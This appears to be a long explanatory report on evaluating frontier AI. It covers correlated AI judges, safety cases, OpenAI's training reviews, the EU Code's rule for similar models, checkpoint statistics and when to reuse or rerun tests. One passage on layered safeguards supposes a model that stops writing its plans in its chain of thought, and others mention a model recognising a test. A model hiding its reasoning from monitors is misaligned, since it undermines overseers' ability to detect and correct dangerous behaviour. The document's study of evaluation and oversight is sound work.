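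*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI models that grade other models' answers, using 1,133 pairs of answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In one example, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. Counting every vote separately gave a result just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance (z = 2.03), but counting each pair once gave a result below it (z = 1.52).

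*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues that found substantial dependence between the errors of more than 350 models, and concludes that agreement between judges shows consistency, not correctness. These results apply only to the models and tasks studied, but choosing judges from different companies does not seem to make their judgements independent.

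### Where shared errors come from

Nobody can calculate reliable correlations between most findings in a system card, because they include evidence such as interviews and human trials. A reviewer can still look for what the findings have in common.

| What the findings share | How one fault can affect several findings | What to check in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A flaw in SecureBio's virology test would affect evaluations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI | Name and version of the benchmark |
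| Harness | The stop signal that erased Pythia's answers could do the same on other tests with that setting | Harness, version and settings |
| Checkpoint | Weaknesses of an early version appear in every trial that used it | Exact version of the model |
| Grader | An AI judge that prefers confident answers makes the same mistake on several tests | Who or what scored the answers |
| Access limits | Every outside tester has too little time or has to work with filters switched on | Time, query limits and safeguards |
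| Underlying facts | METR and Anthropic draw conclusions from the same benchmark scores | Who first produced each score |

Different tests can also miss the same risks. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks used fixed triggers to test only risks that people already understood, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. Only 72 came with a statement of which risks they left out. Passing 20 benchmarks that all use known jailbreaks is little evidence that a model can resist a new kind of attack.

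Dependence between findings can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. If two tests use the same faulty grader, both may wrongly show that a harmless model succeeded at hacking, and a reader may take the second result as confirmation of the first.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that even when every finding is correct, developers can become overconfident about a model's safety if they misjudge how the findings' uncertainties are related. They expect these relationships to become harder to judge as AI agents do more of the research, because copies of one model share training data and weaknesses and can produce far more results than people can compare.

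### How a safety case links claims to evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning that the other methods can leave implicit. It starts with a claim about the system, divides that claim into smaller ones, explains why they are enough to support it, and attaches evidence to each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to cyberattacks. The main claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

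This is an "inability" argument, because it depends on the model being unable to cause the harm. A developer could instead argue that the model could cause the harm but that controls prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. The type of argument determines which evidence is relevant. For example, a test of refusals provides almost no evidence of inability.

Suppose Alder writes a safety case for Alder-2 and lists three findings under the claim that the model cannot help with conventional attacks.

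| Evidence listed | Published by | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-2 solved 3% of hacking tasks | Fernhill Labs | Fernhill's test of 3 March |
| Outside testing found limited hacking ability | Alder, in its system card | Fernhill's test of 3 March |
| The evidence is consistent with low cyber risk | An outside reviewer | Alder's system card |

As the third column shows, the three apparently separate sources all depend on one test. If Fernhill had stopped each attempt after five messages, this part of the safety case would have no good evidence. For Alder, commissioning a test with different tasks and elicitation would strengthen it more than asking another reviewer to read the system card.

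Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument, such as "the model may have recognised the test". Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company search for them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest prioritising defeaters by how likely each doubt is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

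### Putting numbers on confidence

A claim about risk is different from the confidence someone has in that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine and also know that such predictions turn out wrong one time in 20. Similarly, a developer can claim that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing a certain harm and be 95% confident in the argument for that claim. If the developer made a stronger claim, such as that the model poses no risk, it would probably be less confident in the argument.

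To see how confidence combines, Barrett and colleagues took a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They tried two methods. One multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. For 95% confidence overall, both methods required about 99.3% confidence in every component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

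If a developer were only 95% confident in each component, multiplying those confidences would give about 70% overall, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% would give 65%. A full safety case has many more components, so overall confidence would probably be even lower. Barrett and colleagues think such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future.

When every step of an argument must hold, multiplying the confidence in each step can be too pessimistic if the steps tend to fail together. If seven steps each have a 5% chance of failing, multiplication gives 70% confidence overall, but the correct figure is 95% if all seven would fail for the same reason. When a developer has two separate arguments for the same claim, ignoring dependence is too optimistic. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if they are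 independent, but 10% if they share the same flaw. Barrett and colleagues suggest that using several diverse arguments might make high confidence easier to reach, but developers would have to check that the arguments are diverse.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities for individual steps using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates and can then revise them, but they replaced the experts with language models. Other people can repeat this process and inspect the models' reasoning more easily than with a human panel. However, the evidence on AI judges suggests that a panel of ten models may contribute only a few independent opinions.

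The researchers conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying to do so can improve a safety case. This seems right, because a developer that assigns 99% to one step and 80% to another has identified where to do more work, even if neither number is accurate. A decision to release a model because the total came to 95.1% would be much harder to defend.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

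Developers have mostly discussed safety cases as a condition for release, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that a developer should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

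A Chinese-language news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI plans to review the documentation for a training run. The documentation would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. Another member of the team would look for weaknesses and assess the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

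OpenAI's proposal combines several methods. The leaders use expert judgement, but their veto works as a threshold rule because one objection is enough to stop the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically, so a missing response has the same effect as a positive finding. OpenAI also wants a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness.

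The vetoes are less independent than they appear, because all the reviewers work for OpenAI and read the same document. The dissent report should help by giving the reviewers a second account of the risk, although a colleague writes it. Under the proposal, auditors would also get enough access to check the case. This safeguard would be stronger if they could examine the underlying findings as well as the argument.

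In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is about listing risks one by one, since answering every listed risk gives no protection against a risk that nobody listed.

The guidelines also do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as specific to a given context, so a safety argument about a sealed training environment would not justify giving the same model access to customers' computers.

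By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections together are sufficient. It relies more on containment during training and more on the model's own behaviour after deployment, and expects the other protections to help if one fails.

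That expectation also depends on how independent the layers are. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, all three miss one dangerous action in 1,000. But monitoring works better when a model writes its intentions in its chain of thought, and some alignment tests also rely on that reasoning. A model that stopped writing down its plans could weaken two layers at once. A useful safety case would identify such links and estimate their effect.

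### When findings conflict

Combining findings is hardest when two of them seem to disagree. In one historical example, LLaMA 65B received MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% from two different evaluation harnesses. Each score could be accurate for its own setup, and Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records. Averaging them would give 56.25%, a score that neither evaluation produced. Comparable public scores conflict often enough that reviewers need a routine for handling such cases.

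1. **Check the version.** Find out whether the evaluators tested the same checkpoint with the same safeguards. If they did not, use the finding that applies to the version under review.
2. **Check the setup.** Compare the harness, prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget. If they differ, run the model again with one setup or report both scores with an explanation.
3. **Check the claim.** Make sure both scores use the same metric and the same part of the benchmark, and that they answer the same question.
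4. **Consider chance.** If everything else matches, check whether the gap is larger than random variation would normally produce. Only then does it make sense to average the scores.

Suppose Fernhill finds that Alder-2 solves six of 200 hacking tasks (3%). A university group tests the same version with the same setup on 200 other tasks from the same collection, and Alder-2 solves 12 (6%). The gap of three percentage points has a standard error of about two points, so chance could easily explain it. The reviewer can combine the results into 18 of 400, or 4.5%.

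Suppose a third evaluator allows 20 times as many tokens per task and gets a score of 20%. Averaging that with the other results would understate what a well-funded attacker could do. The higher score is the better guide to maximum capability, provided the successes are real. The reviewer should first check for leaked answers and for shortcuts like those that inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

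Some conflicting findings are judgements rather than scores, so no formula can average them. For example, a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic about catastrophic risk would miss METR's doubt about the early warning threshold. An evidence table should therefore record why the assessor reached each conclusion and what evidence would change it.

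## When existing results can replace new tests

Developers release models faster than anyone can test them thoroughly, so someone has to decide which existing results still apply. This decision comes up when a developer applies findings about one model to the next, and when one organisation uses another's results.

### Five conditions for reuse

An existing result can stand in for a new test if it meets five conditions.

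| Condition | What to check | Example of a result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | The old test answers the question that the new decision depends on | A test of refusals, cited to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge |
| Sufficiently similar model | The differences between the two versions are unlikely to change the result | A finding about a model that has since gained a web browser |
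| Comparable setup | The tools, budget and safeguards match the situation that matters now | A hacking test limited to 10 million tokens, when attackers can afford 100 million |
| Adequate provenance | The record shows who ran the test, how, and on which version | A score copied from a website without its settings |
| No new reason for doubt | Nobody has since found a flaw in the test or seen behaviour that contradicts it | A good score on questions that later turned up in the training data |

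Incomplete provenance is easier to repair than a test designed for a different question. The tester may still have the missing settings, but more documentation won't change what the test measured.

Whether a result can be reused also depends on whether it is positive or negative. If the invented model Alder-2 can break into a computer system, a more capable Alder-3 probably can too, so Alder could reuse the positive result. If Alder-2 fails, that is little evidence about what Alder-3 can do. Negative results carry over best to models that are weaker than the tested model or nearly identical to it.

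### The EU's test for similar models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed public rule on reusing evidence from one model for another. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines a "similarly safe or safer" model by comparing it with a "safe reference model". Developers make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

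A reference model must meet three requirements:

- it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

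The developer can then treat a new model as similarly safe or safer if:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the two models, and nothing else, gives reason to expect a material increase in risk.

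The developer can disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially raise the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

These rules cover most of the five conditions. The requirement about new ways of causing harm keeps the claim the same, and the benchmarks and the list of differences test similarity. The rules cover provenance less well for older reference models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code, so a developer could base a comparison on quite limited evidence.

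A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need testing by outside evaluators for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outsiders free access to study the risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of that report for a similarly safe model. The developer must still do its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that remain appropriate.

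The exemptions make sense for a minor update, but together they remove most of the public evidence that could expose a bad comparison. If a developer wrongly decided that a new model was similar to the reference model, outside evaluators might not have tested it, and the developer would not have to publish a summary. Only the AI Office would be sure to see the reasoning. If the developer published a paragraph naming the reference model and giving both sets of scores, others could check the comparison with almost no effort.

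The wording also seems to limit drift. Suppose Alder releases five models in a row, each scoring two points higher than the last on a hacking test. Each increase looks negligible, but the fifth model scores ten points above the original. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, which a model that relied on exemptions presumably has not. Alder would therefore have to compare all five models with the original, and would notice the ten-point increase.

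If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. The developer can only do this if it has kept a record of which models relied on which reference model. Six months is a long time for a model to stay on the market after the main argument for its safety has failed, though the Code separately requires action whenever risks stop being acceptable.

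Evidence of harm from one model can also apply to similar models. Samwald and colleagues list a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as a possible reason to update a report. Other reasons include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget and better evaluation methods. A developer that uses model A's good results to support the case for model B should also reconsider A when something goes wrong with B. Developers must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their justification, so that it is clear when the evidence should no longer be relied on. Developers outside the EU could do this too.

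The rule applies to few companies so far. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that the law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and that hundreds of models may exceed that amount within a few years. If the threshold doesn't change, regulators will probably see many more claims that a new model resembles an old one.

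### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

The Code does not give a number for its "negligible margin of error", and the number chosen can decide whether a model qualifies. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable existing one on ten independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each by luck. The chance that it scores higher on none of them is 1 in 1,024, so without some margin almost no equally capable model would qualify.

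A generous margin creates the opposite problem, because a small test cannot rule out a real increase. If both models get half the answers right on a 200-question test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 10 points better. With 2,000 questions, it runs about three points either way. Both figures treat the two sets of answers as independent, and using the same questions for both models usually narrows the interval. A developer should therefore first set the largest increase it would consider harmless, then use enough questions to rule out anything larger, rather than rely on a short test that finds no statistically significant difference.

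Two models can also have the same average score but different results on individual tasks. If an old and a new model each solve 80 of 100 tasks but fail on entirely different ones, 40 of the 100 results have changed. If the tasks that only the new model solves are the dangerous ones, it is riskier than the old model despite the identical score.

The setup can even reverse a comparison. Batzner and colleagues reproduce results from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for agents, in which two Claude models each worked with two scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

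| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

A developer that used only CORE-Agent would conclude that the newer model was less capable, even though it is far more capable with Claude Code. These results don't involve a dangerous ability, but a hacking test could mislead in the same way. To show that a new model is no more capable than an older one, a developer should test each model with the scaffold that suits it best.

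### What developers do in practice

A developer can write its rule for similar models into its safety framework before it has a particular release to defend. METR (2025) published a sample framework whose risk assessment process includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. The text combines example language with placeholders, and anyone may copy it, though METR does not present it as ideal. A company that fills in the benchmarks and margins in advance will find it harder to adjust them when a new model scores slightly too high.

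Anthropic's recent system cards contain comparisons of this kind. The company judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, an earlier, highly capable model. This argument is sensible because precautions that are adequate for a stronger model should also be adequate for a weaker one. It fails if the newer model is better at even one skill that an attacker needs, or if its safeguards are easier to get around.

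Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 rests partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, about which it makes the same claim. The weak point is the provenance of the Mythos 5.1 results, because the human participants who tested that model had generally used an earlier checkpoint. A reviewer would want to know which weaknesses Anthropic had observed in Opus 5.5 itself.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card also relies on a risk report from the previous month for its conclusion about misalignment. That report may well still apply because it is so recent, but misalignment depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and further training can change those tendencies without changing its capability scores. Lightweight capability benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for reusing findings about those tendencies.

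### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Even two checkpoints of one model may be hard to compare. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a computer network. The earlier one finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six.

Luck could easily produce this gap, so it is weak evidence that the model became twice as good. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 attempts. Of these, 62,120 split the successes between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as three and six. If the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would therefore appear about 37% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its result is usually reported as p ≈ 0.37. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05.

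With so few attempts, the later checkpoint would have needed nine successes to reach that level, since eight would have given a value of about 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The result is no better as evidence that nothing changed. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. The observed scores are around 2.5 times as likely if the true rates are 30% and 60% as if both are 45%, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Someone who already expected further training to help should still think it probably did.

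Whether UK AISI's earlier result can replace a new test depends on the claim. Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete this attack, and the later checkpoint also completed it. A developer that applies safeguards to any model able to complete the attack would make the same decision with either result. The earlier result cannot be reused to claim that the attack fails more often than it succeeds, because the later checkpoint's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

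How much the difference matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times will succeed at least once 83% of the time. At 60% per attempt, the figure is 99%. For an attacker who gets only one attempt before the defenders notice, going from 30% to 60% doubles the risk.

The Code's comparisons apply to single versions of a model, so the two checkpoints would count separately. A doubled score would be a reason to suspect a material increase in risk, even though a long network attack is not a lightweight benchmark. Under the Code, uncertainty calls for a wider safety margin, so a developer could not use the high p-value to argue that the checkpoints were equivalent.

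### What a shared repository saves

To reuse each other's results, testers need a place to find them. Every Eval Ever, the public database described earlier, is the largest attempt to provide one. Batzner and colleagues counted about 230,000 evaluations in it and estimated the cost of rerunning them, assuming that each has 1,000 questions, with about 100 tokens of input and 20 of output per question.

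| Assumption | Cost per evaluation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no AI judge | $0.018 | About $4,000 |
| Mid-priced model with an AI judge | $0.96 | About $221,000 |
| Expensive model with an AI judge | $1.60 | About $368,000 |

The researchers consider the lowest figure unrealistic and call the whole estimate conservative, because it leaves out agents, repeated runs, failed attempts and human labelling, among other things. But a shared database saves this money only if someone would otherwise have rerun the tests, and few people would need all 230,000.

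The cost per evaluation is more useful for deciding whether to reuse a result. A typical automated test costs 96 cents, so a safety team should usually run it again rather than spend an hour investigating an old score. Agent tests cost more, and in the records that Batzner and colleagues analysed, testing one combination of scaffold and model on CORE-Bench Hard cost between $68 and $412. Human trials cost far more still. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million, more than eight times the middle estimate for rerunning the entire database. Sharing results therefore saves the most money on the expensive kinds of evidence, which the database mostly lacks.

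Many of the stored results also don't meet the condition of a comparable setup. In 98% of the rows, the service or software used to run the model is unknown or missing. The database has been more useful for research about evaluation. Other researchers have used it to study when benchmarks stop distinguishing between models, and Batzner and colleagues used it to compare the difficulty of questions across three datasets. Those projects can tolerate some bad records because they draw on thousands of results, but a release decision may depend on a single result.

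### What happened when researchers reran HELM

Batzner and colleagues' rerun of official HELM tests, mentioned earlier, gives some idea of how reliably stored results can be reproduced. It covered three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks, for a total of 42 model-benchmark pairs. The researchers matched individual questions by content and checked whether the old and new scores were identical.

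The researchers could match questions for 39 of the 42 pairs. The other three came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark about pairs of product listings. A software change had given the two runs different questions. To confirm the cause, the researchers installed older versions of the data-processing software, which reproduced the official questions. The same instructions produced the new set when run with newer versions.

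The largest disagreement among the matched pairs was on a reasoning test, where Pythia's official score was zero because its answers were blank. The official run apparently used a hosted service, while the new run used local software. Information about how the model was run is missing from 98% of the database, so a similar fault elsewhere could go unexplained.

On WikiFact, where the settings make answers partly random, the agreement of about 92% held for all three models. If p is the chance that a run gets a question right, two runs agree when both succeed or both fail, so the probability of agreement is

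p² + (1 − p)²

If every question had the same chance of success, 92% agreement between two runs would correspond to a chance of about 4%. Two runs can agree on most questions because the model nearly always fails. On questions with a 50% chance of success, they would agree only half the time. A high rate of agreement therefore does not by itself prove that a capability measurement is reliable. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official files kept one answer per question and the new ones kept five.

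Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not identify the cause. It might have been a different checkpoint, lower numerical precision or another change in the software.

The exercise shows which faults a rerun can expose, but it used old models and ordinary benchmarks, so it cannot show how often safety findings would fail a rerun. None of the explained mismatches came from a change in the model. Someone reusing the official scores could therefore have fully met the condition that the models be similar and still drawn a false conclusion about Pythia.

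### Testing once and sharing the result

If developers and governments trusted the same tester, a model would need to take each test only once. In 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, announced a plan of this kind with the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. The two would develop tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could choose to share the results with a global network of government institutes. Governments could then build less testing capacity of their own, and small developers could use the same tests as large ones.

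The plan was narrower than "test once" suggests. Scale gave mathematics, reasoning and coding as example subjects, so the results would have replaced few of the findings that support a conclusion about biological weapons. Sharing was also voluntary. A developer could keep a disappointing result private, and the institutes would then see only the results that developers chose to share.

Scale promised further details within weeks and hoped for similar programmes with other countries' institutes. Later system cards show that governments still do their own testing, so the arrangement has not visibly replaced it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has separate sections on work by UK AISI and CAISI. The cards don't establish whether anyone used the arrangement, because the two institutes may have examined different subjects and a developer could have shared Scale's results without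 announcing it.

Joint testing can also reduce repetition. The UK and US institutes both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using some of the same benchmarks. When institutes work together, the developer can negotiate access once and answer each technical question once. However, the number of test runs falls only if one institute accepts the other's results. If both run the same test, the second run is a replication, which the institutes may want.

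A government may also have reasons not to rely on a foreign partner. It might have classified knowledge it can't put into a shared test, or worry about attacks in its own language and on its own infrastructure. The two institutes could still share the general tests and run the sensitive ones separately.

International support for cooperation has continued, at least in published statements. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, including staff of several government institutes. It describes research on managing AI's risks as an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It also calls for more information sharing, even among competitors, and secure access for independent third parties. It sets research priorities but does not commit any institute to accept another's findings.

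### Dividing the tests among several parties

The Scale plan had a public institute help design the tests and a private company run them. Buck's essay on third-party assessment proposes instead that the developer report most of the facts and outsiders produce only a few. Under the EU Code, developers recognise the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing would save them the work of building their own tests, but each developer would still have to run them.

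Testers could also divide the work by risk. Suppose four organisations each test a model for all four risks that the Code singles out, running 16 tests in total: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If each tested only for the risk it knew best, they would need only four tests, but nobody else would catch a tester's mistakes. If each tester misses a dangerous capability 10% of the time, assigning two testers to each risk would cut the chance that both miss it to 1%, as long as their errors are independent. This would take eight tests, half the original number, and keep most of the protection, provided the two testers use different methods.

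SecureBio, Apollo Research and METR have already specialised in roughly this way, although nobody assigned them their subjects. When the division is informal, each party may assume another has covered a risk that nobody tested. A published list of who is responsible for what would avoid that.

### Obstacles to sharing

An evaluator that publishes its test questions makes its results easy to check but may ruin the test for future models. If it keeps the questions private, other testers cannot rerun the test or judge whether it suits their purpose. One solution, which Scale proposed, is for a single organisation to keep the questions and run the test for everyone, but its mistakes would then affect every developer at once.

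**Confidentiality.** Evaluators often sign agreements with the developer that restrict what they can share, even with another evaluator. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office the available reports from outside evaluators as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Developers must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is useful, but if 10% of the answers were scored wrongly, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including such an error. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 samples would raise the chance to 96%.

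Confidentiality also makes it harder for a developer to use a competitor's model as its reference. The Code requires the developer to have sufficient visibility into the reference model's characteristics. It assumes this visibility for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. With less information, the developer would have to justify that it knows enough and allow a wider safety margin. Most reuse between models will probably happen within one company as a result.

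**Liability.** Suppose Fernhill Labs tests Alder-2, and the developer, Alder, later cites the result for Alder-3 without asking Fernhill. If Alder-3 then helps someone attack a hospital, Fernhill could face questions about a model it never tested. It might respond by banning reuse in its contracts or by adding so many caveats that the result becomes useless to others. Financial auditing handles a similar problem by making the external auditor solely responsible for the final opinion, whoever did the underlying work. The Code likewise makes the developer responsible for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. If whoever reuses a result always accepts responsibility for judging that it still applies, the original tester is responsible only for the original test.

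**Leakage into training.** Sharing test questions and answers makes them more likely to end up in a model's training data. Under the Code, developers may not train on material from outside evaluators' post-release test runs without express permission, but this doesn't protect results posted online, where another company might collect them. To detect leakage, a tester can keep a small set of questions unpublished. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult private ones, the published results are no longer fit for reuse.

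### Wasteful duplication and useful replication

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, includes replication by third parties among its criteria. This is compatible with the aim of testing once and sharing the results if people have a reason to repeat a test, usually that the first result might be wrong in a way that matters.

Rerunning a test is wasteful when the outcome couldn't affect any decision, or when the second run would repeat every likely mistake of the first. If UK AISI and CAISI both sent the same prompts to the same hosted model with the same harness, the second run would mainly measure chance variation. Replication is valuable when an important decision depends on a single result, when the original tester had an interest in the outcome, or when the second team uses a different setup. The HELM rerun was useful because differences in software revealed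 the faults.

A criterion that counted every rerun equally would encourage developers to choose the cheapest ones. A developer could pay an outsider a few dollars to repeat some multiple-choice tests and report a high replication rate, even though nobody had checked the expert probing that its main conclusion depended on. It would be better to identify the findings that would change the decision if they were wrong, and count how many of those someone else has checked.

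A replication can be partial. Suppose Fernhill published results for 200 hacking tasks but scored 20 of them wrongly. A second team that checked 20 tasks at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the errors, and could then decide whether to check the rest. Rescoring existing transcripts takes even less work because it doesn't require access to the model, though it can't reveal weak elicitation.

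### A rule for deciding when to retest

A developer should retest when

chance of changing the decision × loss avoided > cost of the test

The cost of a new test should include staff time and any delay to the release. The chance that the test will change the decision is lower than the chance that the model has changed, because the test might miss the change.

Suppose Alder gives Alder-3 further training and considers reusing Fernhill's result for Alder-2. Alder thinks there is a 4% chance that the new model has gained a dangerous hacking ability. Finding that ability would avoid $2 million of losses on average, after paying for the safeguards. Repeating Fernhill's test would cost $50,000, so the test is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2.5% chance of correctly changing the decision.

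If the test would detect the ability 60% of the time, that chance is 4% × 60% = 2.4%. The expected benefit is $48,000, slightly less than the cost, so Alder could reasonably reuse the old result. If a better test for the same price would detect the ability 90% of the time, the chance is 3.6% and the expected benefit is $72,000, so Alder should retest.

False alarms reduce the benefit a little. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test has a 4.8% chance of making Alder add safeguards to a harmless model. If unnecessary safeguards cost $100,000, the expected loss is $4,800. The better test is still worthwhile, with a net benefit of about $67,000 before its cost.

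The inputs are guesses, and a developer could choose them to justify whatever it already wanted to do. The rule is most useful for finding out which guess matters. In this example, Alder needs to know whether the probability of a new ability is nearer 1% or 10%, and a quick automated test costing a few hundred dollars could help it find out. Under the Code, developers similarly run lighter evaluations at set points and do a fuller assessment if the results warrant one.

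A bigger problem is that the developer pays for the test while other people may suffer most of the loss. If Alder expected to bear only $500,000 of the $2 million, it would value the better test at $18,000 and skip it, even though the test would be worth its cost to society. This is a good argument for letting a regulator or an independent assessor set the loss figure, or for requiring new tests unless the developer can justify reuse. The Code takes the second approach with outside evaluations.

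For Claude Mythos Preview, whether the rule supports more testing depends on the decision being made. If the developer will apply the same safeguards to any model that can finish the network attack, another 40 attempts with each checkpoint will almost certainly not change the decision. If it would restrict access further once the model succeeds more than half the time, the existing ten attempts don't settle whether the model meets that threshold, and the extra attempts could well be worth running.
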